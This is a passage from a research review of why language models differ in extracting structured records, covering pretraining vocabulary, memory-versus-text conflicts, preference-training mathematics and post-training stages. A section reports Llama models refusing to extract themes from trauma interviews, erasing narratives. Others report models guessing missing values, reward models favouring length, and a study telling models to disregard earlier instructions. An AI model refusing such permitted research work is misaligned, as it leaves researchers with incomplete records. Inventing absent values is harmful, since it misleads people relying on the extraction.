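Here Q(w) is the word w's share of the benchmark's words, P(w) is its share of the corpus's words, and the sum runs over every word in the benchmark. Because −log₂ P(w) grows as a word gets rarer in the corpus, UCE is high when words that are common in the benchmark are rare in the corpus. A lower UCE means the corpus matches the benchmark more closely.

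Take an invented benchmark with a vocabulary of three words:

| Word | Share in benchmark | Share in corpus A | Share in corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| fever | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| furosemide | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

- Corpus A: 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.50 bits
- Corpus B: 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.03 + 0.25 × 6.64 = 2.42 bits

Corpus A has the same word shares as the benchmark, so its score of 1.50 bits is the lowest possible. Both corpora contain all three words, but Corpus B scores 0.92 bits higher, entirely because "furosemide" is so rare in it. Similarly, the real corpora each contained nearly all of the benchmark vocabulary but differed in how often those words appeared.

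For the largest models, the corpus with the lower UCE gave the higher accuracy on all eight benchmarks that Kim and colleagues plot. FineWeb-Edu led on four tests of mostly scientific knowledge, DCLM on two tests about social situations and everyday scenes, and the older C4 on two tests of common sense. To check that these results weren't due to chance in which documents were picked, the researchers trained the smallest model on five random samples from each of the three larger corpora, and samples from the same corpus gave nearly the same results.

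The corpora also differ in genre and in how carefully they were filtered, so this comparison can't show that vocabulary itself matters. A second experiment varied the vocabulary within one corpus, DCLM. The researchers pooled the words of seven benchmarks, ranked DCLM's documents by how much each raised UCE against that pool, and kept the top 20, 40, 60 or 80%. They then trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection and from the full corpus, three times each.

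Accuracy on the seven targeted benchmarks rose each time the filter became stricter, by about 14 percentage points for each bit that UCE fell. The filter lowered UCE by only a fraction of a bit, so the actual gain was about four points. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend. In FineWeb-Edu, accuracy rose by about 8 points per bit, and most of the gain came from discarding the worst fifth of the documents.

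This is good evidence that the choice of text can raise performance on one kind of task and leave others unchanged. Kim and colleagues call the gains an upper bound because they used the benchmarks' own words to choose the documents. UCE also ignores word order, and it failed to rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

The result may not apply to extraction, for two reasons. First, these were base models, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether the effect survives post-training. Second, the tests were multiple-choice, and the software took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the models never had to write anything. In extraction, the document usually contains the words of the answer. A model that can copy "furosemide" from the note has less need to have seen the word before, so vocabulary may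 matter less.

Pretraining data probably still affects what a model extracts. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) swapped rarer words into grammatical sentences, and every base model in the study gave the sentences lower probabilities. The evidence on extraction itself consists of individual cases. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compares how well Llama 3.1 8B and an older, much smaller kind of model find and classify names in text. The older model missed the name "Marcello Cuttitta" and Llama found it, which the paper attributes to Llama's wider pretraining. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and the models differ in many other ways.

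### An encyclopedia against everyday speech

Kim's corpora were all large collections of general text. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) compares two very different ones. The 1911 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica has articles averaging about 1,090 words. BabyLM 2026 mixes speech to children, dialogue, simple Wikipedia text and similar material, and its average document has fewer than nine words. The researchers trained several kinds of small model on samples of 10 million and 37 million words from each corpus, using matching recipes, and repeated every run with a second random seed.

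The two corpora produced models with different strengths. In all 20 matched comparisons, the BabyLM models were better at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, by 6 to 11 points. In 18 of the 20, the Britannica models were better at entity tracking, a synthetic test in which a text describes objects moving between boxes and the model has to choose the correct final state. Entity tracking is closer to extraction, which also requires keeping track of which value belongs to which thing, but the test is still very different from extracting data from a discharge summary.

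The entity-tracking gap was unstable. The main models had 58 million parameters and learned partly by imitating larger models trained on the same corpus, a method called distillation. When trained on 10 million words, the Britannica version scored 37.1% and the BabyLM version 14.8%, where guessing would give 20%. Without distillation the gap shrank to three points, and with the second seed it reversed. At 37 million words, the gap was about five points with or without distillation.

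BabyLM's text also breaks into about 1.37 times as many tokens for the same number of words, so its models trained for longer. When Vaira and colleagues cut the BabyLM models' training to the same number of steps as Britannica's, BabyLM kept its lead on grammar in all four models they retrained, and Britannica kept its lead on entity tracking in three. They suspect that long passages on a single topic help with tracking, but two corpora aren't enough to separate this from the other differences between an encyclopedia and conversation. The models are also thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones, and a modern corpus probably contains plenty of both kinds of text.

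### Legal knowledge and the threshold for "yes"

A model may have learned a great deal about a field and still extract information from its documents poorly. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell when a French court had applied an article of the Civil Code without citing it. Their benchmark has 1,015 passage-article pairs, and legal experts judged that the court had applied the article in 44% of them. The task is annotation, but it resembles extracting a yes/no field that requires some inference.

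One of the models, SaulLM-7B, had extra training on legal documents. The researchers first ran a supervised test. They left the model unchanged and used the experts' labels to train a simple classifier on its internal representation of each pair. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guesswork. SaulLM scored 0.47, the highest of the individual models.

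They then asked SaulLM the question directly, with no training on the labels. It answered "yes" for 95% of the pairs and scored 0.03. Its F1 of 0.61 is what a program that always answered "yes" would get.

The first result shows that SaulLM's internal state contained information about whether a court had applied an article, since a simple classifier could recover it. The second shows that the model hardly used that information in its own answers. Floro and colleagues conclude that legal training improved the model's representations without calibrating how much evidence it needs to answer "yes". The supervised classifier learned that threshold from the labels. In a zero-shot task the model has only its default threshold, so two models that understand a note equally well can fill in a field differently because their defaults differ.

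The study is weaker evidence on what pretraining on legal text contributes. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, scored 0.46 after the same supervised training, about the same as SaulLM. JuriBERT, which was pretrained on French legal text, scored 0.37, lower than the 0.41 scored by a method that only weighted words by their frequency.

Legal training can't explain the excess of "yes" answers either, because three general models answered "yes" between 94% and 96% of the time. The threshold for answering "yes" can also vary widely within one family of models. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" for 22% of the pairs, while the 70-billion-parameter version, which the researchers ran in a compressed form, did so for 84%. The experiment can't show whether this threshold comes from pretraining or post-training. Testing that would take something like swapping the fine-tuning data between base models.

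The benchmark was designed to be hard. It contains only pairs to which another model, OpenAI's o3, had already answered "yes", and the experts rejected more than half of them. The two main annotators agreed on 66.6% of the pairs (kappa 0.33), and a third annotator decided the rest. About two-thirds of the false positives from the researchers' best combination of models were pairs the two had disagreed on. The models might have answered "yes" at more reasonable rates on easier questions.

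### Field names and habitual pairings

A field name is a very short instruction, so a model has to infer the rest of its meaning from training. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* found that Llama 3.1 8B's most common error was finding the right name but giving it the wrong type, which accounted for 38.2% of its mistakes. Some types have definitions few people would guess. The guidelines for one widely used dataset classify "Permian" as "miscellaneous" because that category includes adjectives and other words derived from names.

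Two experiments on structured output confirm that the wording of a schema affects what a model produces. Many systems enforce a fixed format by writing each field name themselves and letting the model fill in the value, so the name becomes part of the text the model is continuing. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) changed only the name of the field in which a model writes out its reasoning, and the accuracy of the model's answers changed. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) used schema descriptions that conflicted with the prompt's instructions on a classification task. Some models made little use of the descriptions, while others followed them over the prompt. Neither experiment traced a default meaning back to a model's training text, though a corpus could well be the source of one.

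*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared stereotyped associations in models with how often the same words occurred together in the models' own pretraining data. The associations appeared early in pretraining and correlated with these word pairings, and post-training mostly preserved the correlation. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in a fully open corpus. The models' judgements of which were more popular followed these counts more closely than they followed Wikipedia page views.

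*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) altered the composition of the pretraining data and found that this determined which shortcuts a model learned for comparing entities, and when it learned them. This supports a causal explanation for correlations like these, although they could have other causes.

None of these studies gave the model a document that could override the associations it learned in pretraining. Furosemide is commonly paired with potassium chloride, for example, and it is unknown how often a model would extract both from a note that lists only furosemide. To find out, researchers could take a model with an open pretraining corpus and check whether the values it invents are the ones that most often accompany the note's drugs in that corpus.

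### When the text contradicts a remembered fact

The conflict between memory and text is the best supported of the five routes. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and made ten fictitious versions of each with new names, dates and numbers. It asked the same 12 questions about each version. Some were purely extractive questions, with the answer stated in the text, which are very similar to filling in a field.

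For extractive questions whose answers changed with the document, all nine models were 1.9 to 9.3 points less accurate on the fictitious versions. The drop was statistically significant for six of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the study, dropped by 3.1 points, which could be due to chance.

At most 1% of the models' wrong extractive answers matched the real-world fact, so recalling that fact instead of using the document explains few of the errors. Losses were smaller, at 3.3 points or less, on extractive questions whose answer was the same in both versions, even though everything around the answer was fictitious. This suggests that the models had more trouble producing an unfamiliar value than reading an unfamiliar document, though Tighidet and colleagues don't identify the mechanism.

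As the researchers replaced more of the names and numbers with fictitious ones, accuracy fell, reached its lowest point when about half were fictitious, and then partly recovered. A document that mixes well-known facts with surprising ones may therefore be riskier than one about people and places that no model has heard of. In medical documents, most patients are unknown to models, but the drugs they take are familiar.

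Models answer from memory more often when the text is short. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a single false statement, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. On average, the models gave the memorized capital 30% of the time. Larger models did so more often, partly because they had memorized more facts. In 17 models, memorized answers were also clearly more common for countries that people write about more, as one would expect if the pretraining data were responsible. But this pattern disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, perhaps because even obscure countries appeared often enough in their pretraining data for them to memorize the capitals.

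When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models relied more on the text. Real documents are usually longer and more coherent than that, which may help explain why Tighidet's models so rarely answered from memory. Changing the wording of the question also shifted results, by up to 95 percentage points for Qwen3-14B. A single test therefore can't measure a model's tendency to rely on memory, because that tendency varies with the passage and the question.

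Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, also found a weak effect in the reverse of extraction, where nine models turned structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. False facts lowered the average score for faithfulness to the input by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, as scored by another AI model. The drop was more than three times as large when scored by a second model, which agreed less well with human raters. In one of the clear failures, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the true year, 1620.

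All these experiments compare documents. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models from scratch to test whether the corpus makes a model rely on memory. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text with the names of people, places and other entities replaced by placeholders such as PERSON184, so it couldn't learn facts about them.

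The table gives the accuracy of a pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. The first two rows use SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in a supplied passage. The third row uses Natural Questions, with passages that a search engine found.

| Test | Ordinary corpus | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD without the passage | 24.7% | 1.1% |
| SQuAD with the passage | 47.7% | 53.8% |
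| Natural Questions with retrieved passages | 35.7% | 44.9% |

The model without names could recall almost no facts but made better use of the text it was given. It also declined to answer more often in the search test (19% of cases versus 11%), which would matter for a field where not_documented is the right value. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining data can change how a model processes a document. However, the tests weren't zero-shot, because Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each task. They also put placeholders into the test passages for the second model, so the two models received slightly different text. The researchers report that the trend held when they varied this step.

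### Languages with little training text

A language that barely appears in the corpus is an extreme case of unfamiliar vocabulary. Kochelka and colleagues asked for their sentences in four languages, including Upper Sorbian, a relative of Czech with about 25,000 speakers. The scores measure faithfulness to the input on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Models | English | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.97 | 4.85 |
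| Medium | 4.94 | 4.29 |
| Small | 4.70 | 1.43 |

The small models failed, often writing in the wrong language or copying the input unchanged. The large models' output was faithful, though much less fluent in Upper Sorbian than in English. If extraction works the same way, two models that agree on English notes could disagree badly on notes in a minor language, especially if one model is small. Extraction may be easier than writing in the language, though, because the model only has to read it and can fill in the form in English.

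The mix of languages in fine-tuning seems to matter less. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025), in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, fine-tuned models to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With equal amounts of data, the multilingual model XLM-R did better on German, French, Hindi and Chinese when fine-tuned on English alone than when fine-tuned on a mix of languages that excluded the one being tested. But XLM-R's pretraining data had already included all of these languages.

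### Test documents in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test material in a training corpus, can make two models look different when only their exposure to the test differs. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites a 2024 report that found contamination levels of 1% to 45% across widely used benchmarks. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, even training on altered versions of test questions can raise scores almost as much as training on clean examples from the same domain.

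Tables can also leak into pretraining data. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) describes earlier work that found models had memorised much of Iris and Wine, two small datasets often used in teaching. For Adult, a larger dataset, the signs of memorisation were mostly in the column headings and first rows.

Contamination doesn't fully explain the result on vocabulary. Kim and colleagues searched samples of their corpora for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark. Nine of the 12 benchmarks had matches for fewer than 0.3% of their items. The researchers also removed the matching documents from DCLM, filtered it again and retrained the model, which kept 3.4 points of its 4.1-point gain. A search for exact runs of words would miss paraphrases, though.

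Seeing a document in training affects extraction differently from seeing the completed record. The 91 articles in the brain-imaging comparison were published, so some models may have been trained on them. That could have made the text more familiar without revealing how the experts had filled in the 22 fields. Private hospital notes are a safer test, as long as nobody has released them.

### What outsiders know about commercial corpora

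These methods can't explain why Claude and GPT returned different records for the same article, because outsiders can't examine either model's pretraining data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* describes most training corpora as inaccessible and uses an open one for that reason.

The pretraining data of models that anyone can download is often no better documented than that of closed models. Goworek and Dubossarsky had to assume that Llama 3's corpus included common language datasets, because Meta hasn't published it. Fouilhé and colleagues could give only the reported corpus sizes for the models they used, 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 and 1 to 3 trillion for Ministral-3. They used a general list of word frequencies to estimate how often each country appeared in the corpora, and warned that the actual frequencies may differ.

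Researchers can test a closed model by changing the document instead of the corpus, as Tighidet and colleagues did with Claude. An extraction team could do the same by replacing the names, dates and doses in a sample of its notes and running the same prompt again. If two models agree much less often on the altered notes than on the originals, their earlier agreement probably depended on familiarity with the original details.

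## How does training on human feedback change what a model extracts?

Training on human feedback changes how likely a model is to give one answer over another, which can make two models' answers more or less alike. A simple formula describes this change, but its effect on extraction is mostly conjecture. No published study appears to have run the same zero-shot extraction task on a general-purpose model after each stage of its post-training. The closest evidence comes from question answering, opinion surveys and models tuned specifically for extraction.

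### Learning a reward from ranked answers

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early example of RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. This was the SFT stage.
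2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the winner of each pair.
3. Reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts then shifted the language model towards answers with high rewards.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The Bradley-Terry model turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

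P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The predicted probability that a contractor prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by 1, the output with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

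The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward is based on noisy judgements. Extraction made up only 1.9% of the customer prompts in the reward data, compared with 45.6% for generating text. The reward for leaving a field empty was therefore mostly extrapolated from what people liked in other kinds of answer. Post-training for current models may include far more extraction, but outsiders can't check this for commercial models.

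### How the reward changes the odds

The last step looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving far from its starting point. In the standard form, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the quantity to maximise is:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- π(y) is the new model's probability of giving answer y.
- π_ref(y) is the same probability under the reference model, which is usually the model after SFT.
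- KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the models are identical and positive otherwise.
- β is the weight on this penalty.

For one prompt, the whole expression is a sum over the possible answers:

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

To find the maximum, define a new distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

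Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the sum cancels π_ref and leaves:

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z, and the divergence can't be negative, so the expression is largest when π equals π*. The best model therefore multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. For two answers to the same prompt, dividing one probability by the other removes Z. Taking logarithms then gives:

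**new log-odds = reference log-odds + reward difference / β**

The first term carries over what the model learned in pretraining and SFT, and the second adds the preferences.

DPO uses the same formula in reverse, calculating the reward difference between two answers from how much training has changed their relative odds. Rafailov and colleagues put that difference into the Bradley-Terry model, so the language model's own probabilities predict which answer people chose. Each training step improves this prediction by raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

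Real training only approximates this optimum, because it stops after a limited number of steps and one set of parameters has to serve every prompt. Ouyang and colleagues got their best results with β between 0.01 and 0.02. A reward difference of 0.02 corresponds to people choosing one answer 50.5% of the time, but with β at 0.02 it would move the log-odds by 1 at the optimum. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that in some cases the optimum turns a majority preference into near certainty. The optimum can also carry over a bias in the reference model, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

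Some recent training has no penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that this penalty is absent from the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy, or checkpoint, after each training stage. The formula describes OLMo 3's DPO stage better than its reinforcement learning stage.

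### Two models and the smoking field

The discharge note about the man with pneumonia doesn't mention smoking. Suppose one reference model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.3, and both put the rest on not_documented. The reward applies to whole answers, so we compare two records that differ only in this field. All the numbers here are invented, and "shift" means the reward difference divided by β.

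| Probability of "no" | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After a shift of 1 towards not_documented | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| After a shift of 1 towards "no" | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The first model starts with log-odds of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Subtracting 1 gives −0.59, which is a probability of 0.36.

If the software always takes the likelier value, the reference models disagree. Applying the same shift to both models, in either direction, makes them agree, so training at two laboratories with similar preferences could remove a difference that came from pretraining. But the first model can end at 0.36 or 0.80 depending on the shift, so the same base model can give opposite answers under different preferences. If the first model shifts towards not_documented and the second towards "no", they swap answers and still disagree.

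A shift of 1 matters here because neither model strongly favoured one answer. If the reference model had given "no" a probability of 0.98, the same shift towards not_documented would have lowered it only to about 0.95. Preference training should therefore have the most influence on fields where the text and the earlier training don't determine the answer.

### Filling a silent field or leaving it empty

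Whether human feedback pushes a model to fill in fields that the source text doesn't cover would depend on whether the people giving it prefer complete-looking answers or an honest "not stated". Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training when it conflicted with other goals, but told the people who evaluated the finished models to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Putting helpfulness first in training plausibly encourages a model to guess at missing values, though this is conjecture.

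The same paper has the closest thing to a stage-by-stage extraction test. The researchers gave the models questions about supplied passages from SQuADv2 and told them to answer "Not in background" if a passage didn't contain enough information. This is similar to a field that allows not_documented. The table gives zero-shot F1, which here measures word overlap between an answer and the reference.

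| Model | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52.0 | 58.7 | 64.3 |
| After SFT | 36.9 | 46.5 | 57.7 |
| After RLHF | 45.4 | 47.4 | 43.7 |
| After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in | 45.5 | 47.2 | 59.9 |

The largest model had its biggest drop at RLHF, and mixing in pretraining text recovered most of it. The two smaller models had already lost more than ten points at SFT, and RLHF didn't lower their scores further. So even within one family, the stage that lowered scores most depended on model size.

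The comparison between stages isn't exact, because reinforcement learning began from a slightly different SFT model than the one in the table. Some of the drop may also come from wordiness, since F1 penalises a correct answer given in a full sentence. F1 also combines invented answers with missed ones, although the two errors mean different things in a record. *ExtractBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark, counts them separately.

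Human ratings in the same study moved in the opposite direction. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. InstructGPT had both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't show which stage helped.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested newer models on questions they should decline to answer. It followed Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, from a Llama 3.1 base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. When the context lacked necessary information, the model's ability to decline fell sharply at SFT. On most other kinds of unanswerable question, this ability tended to improve through SFT and DPO, but it got worse after reinforcement learning, perhaps because clear-cut rewards discourage a model from admitting uncertainty. If the same happened in extraction, models with more of this training would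 leave fewer fields empty, but this is conjecture.

A training stage can also make a model both answer more and refuse more. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which tested facts recalled from memory, DPO made OLMo 3 7B Instruct give more claims supported by evidence and also refuse more often. Describing a model as generally more or less willing to fill in a field may therefore be too simple.

### Longer and more typical answers

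Reward models can give too much weight to features that people care little about. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined several such features, including length, and found that on average they correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. Training a language model with such a reward model would favour longer answers even if users didn't want them.

The effect of length bias on extracted records is untested. It can't lengthen a field that accepts only "yes", "no" or not_documented, but it could lengthen a list of drugs or add unrequested remarks to a free-text value. Some of the four commercial models in the brain-imaging comparison added such remarks, but their post-training is not public, so length bias is only one possible cause.

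A second bias favours typical text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people like familiar wording for its own sake. They model the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, so a positive α means typical text gets a bonus. Using 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, they estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and typical wording may simply be clearer.

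Putting this reward into the formula gives:

new log-odds = (1 + α/β) × reference log-odds + usefulness difference / β

Suppose that α/β is 1 and both values of the smoking field are equally useful. The reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 become about 0.69 and 0.16. The models move apart because the value that was already more likely in each model becomes even more likely. At temperature zero, this wouldn't change either record, since each model would still output the same value. At higher temperatures, repeated runs of the same model would match more often, while the two models' outputs would match less often.

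The bias itself is measured, but on preference data for general assistants. Its effect on extraction is conjecture.

Post-training makes a model's repeated answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarising, coding and arithmetic, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They compared two lines of OLMo 3: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and another 4 points at DPO, while Instruct lost 38% at SFT and another 23 points at DPO. Both ended with little more than a third of the original diversity.

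The difference probably comes from the training data. Think's SFT examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct also started from the Think model after SFT, so it had recovered some diversity before DPO reduced it again. Human preferences are therefore only one possible reason a model's answers become uniform. In extraction, less variety would make one model's runs more consistent, but it wouldn't make different models choose the same value.

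### Sensitive text and refusals

Some models refuse to extract information from distressing text. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) gave two small Llama Instruct models interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. The researchers divided most of the interviews into short passages and used zero-shot prompts to ask for the themes in each, without a fixed schema. The models' safety guardrails, which can make them refuse requests, led to what the researchers call "substantial narrative erasure".

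Refusals of this kind would leave gaps where the text is most sensitive, so the remaining records would give a misleading picture of the group. Zhu and colleagues observed this effect but can't show which training stage caused it, because they didn't test the base models or the checkpoints between stages. Both SFT examples and preference pairs can teach refusal. The models they tested date from 2024 and had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the problem may be much smaller in current models.

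A model might also process sensitive text but lean towards the more innocent value. The closest evidence comes from a coin-flip test in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026). In each of 400 messages, a user says that a coin will decide between a harmless request and a harmful one. The message stops just before the result, and Nguyen measured the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Nothing in the message makes either more likely. The messages varied which request came first and which side of the coin led to each, so a general bias towards "heads" would cancel out.

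Most base models treated the coin as fair. Many post-trained models favoured the side that led to the harmless request. Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct gave that side a probability of about 83%, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave it only 54%, and one small Gemma model slightly favoured the other side.

Nguyen then tracked this preference through the training stages of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo models. In the Instruct line, it was absent after SFT and appeared at DPO. In the Think line, it didn't appear at any stage, even though that line also included DPO. Instruct's DPO pairs ranked chat responses, while Think's compared a strong model's reasoning with a weak model's, so what the pairs rewarded seems to matter more than the use of DPO. Some of Instruct's pairs also came from an AI judge, so even the preference in that line may owe little to direct human feedback.

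An ambiguous field is like a coin flip in that the text doesn't settle the answer. If one model is more biased toward harmless content than another, the two might therefore disagree on whether an unclear note documents illegal drug use. Nobody has tested this on extraction.

### Which preferences survive later training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained preferences into three base models and then tried to remove them from one. They used multiple-choice survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently, and varied the share of training examples with one group's answer from 0% to 100%. They trained some models with SFT alone and others with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and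 rewards the better ones.

On questions that the training data covered, every training sequence produced models more one-sided than their data. Sequences that ended in GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least, and letting the models reason before answering also reduced the exaggeration. In extraction, if a lab's training examples usually use "no" for fields that the source text doesn't address, its model might similarly do so almost every time, though no one has tested this.

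A second round of SFT with equal numbers of each group's answers brought the model back to neutral, but DPO with balanced data left its preference almost unchanged. The log-odds formula predicts the DPO result, because balanced pairs create no reward difference and so leave the log-odds unchanged. SFT has no term that holds the model to its earlier odds, so new examples can overwrite them. A default learned in SFT could therefore survive preference training that doesn't address it.

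Earlier training also affected how models responded to instructions. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer. In two-stage training, models that were neutral after both stages switched 58% of the time, while those that became neutral only at the second stage switched 5% to 7%. Two models that respond alike to one prompt may therefore respond very differently to another.

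These preferences came from training data designed to create them, unlike the stereotypes studied in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, which came from ordinary pretraining text. Post-training changed the strength of those stereotypes only slightly. The preference for stereotyped statements about professions became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2. The preference for racial stereotypes weakened slightly in all three.

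The researchers also copied internal activity between each base model and its post-trained version. They disrupted the part of a sentence that triggered a stereotype in one model, then restored it using activity from the other. This worked about as well as using the model's own activity, which suggests that post-training left the underlying representation largely intact. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

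The formula may explain why a preference for harmless options can appear during DPO while stereotypes hardly change. Preference data often ranks a harmless answer above a harmful one, but may contain few pairs that differ only in a stereotype. Without a consistent reward difference between two answers, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. A model that adds potassium chloride whenever a note lists furosemide might keep doing so for the same reason, but this is conjecture.

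### Training a model for extraction itself

Several teams have measured how post-training on extraction tasks affects extraction, and the clearest gains are in following a format. *Extract-0* (2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter model that already had reasoning training. On 1,000 unseen tasks, the share of outputs in valid JSON rose from 42.7% to 79.9% after SFT and to 89.0% after GRPO. General post-training probably helps too, since Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3, but those constraints covered all kinds of requests, including limits on length.

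Gains in accuracy depend more on the training method. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained models to extract overlapping, unique and conflicting statements. SFT gave the largest and most consistent improvements, raising the smallest model's F1 by 33 to 73 points across four tasks. GRPO helped less, perhaps because a single reward for the whole output gives little information about which item was wrong. DPO was unstable and often did worse than prompting alone on conflicting statements.

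*PVminerLLM2* (2026) found a similar problem when extracting what patients say about their experiences. Standard DPO lowered a small model's F1 on the main categories from about 77 after SFT to 70.2, while the paper's modified method raised it to 81.4. The preferred and rejected records in this task differ very little, and standard DPO seems to handle such pairs badly. The same problem could arise with any schema where the right and wrong records differ by a single value.

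DPO improved extraction from clinical notes in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026). One 7-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.67 after SFT and to 0.71 after DPO. But the study applied DPO only to models that had already scored above 0.6, so the result doesn't show how DPO would affect weaker ones.

In all these experiments, the training showed the model what a good record looks like. General preference data mostly consists of ranked conversations and essays, and its effect on the same records could be very different. OLMo 3's checkpoints are public, so researchers could run the same notes and schema through the checkpoint from each training stage and see where the answers change.

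## Can the effects of pretraining and human feedback be told apart?

Researchers can partly separate the effects of pretraining and human feedback in open models by training the same base model further in different ways, but they can't do this with commercial models. The closest experiments give conflicting results on which effect is larger, apparently because the answer depends on the behaviour. These experiments used decision scenarios, conversations and annotation tasks such as fact-checking. None tested extraction, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

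### Why comparing two commercial models doesn't work

When GPT and Claude return different records for the same note, almost everything about the two systems differs, including the training corpus, size, tokenizer, and every stage of post-training. Vendors may also add hidden instructions to the prompt, and each runs its models on its own software.

Even sampling settings are hard to match across commercial models. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, sent the same fact-checking prompts to seven of these models. They ran GPT-4o and Gemini 3.8 Flash at temperature zero, but Anthropic doesn't let users change the sampling settings of Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. They also point out that such a test can't trace a behaviour to training, because the base models aren't available for comparison.

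Suppose model A combines base model 1 with post-training recipe 1 and writes "no" for 60% of the fields that a note doesn't mention. Model B combines base model 2 with recipe 2 and does so for 20%. Nobody outside the two companies can build the other two combinations, base model 1 with recipe 2 and base model 2 with recipe 1. Each row of the table gives a different set of rates that fits what an outsider can observe.

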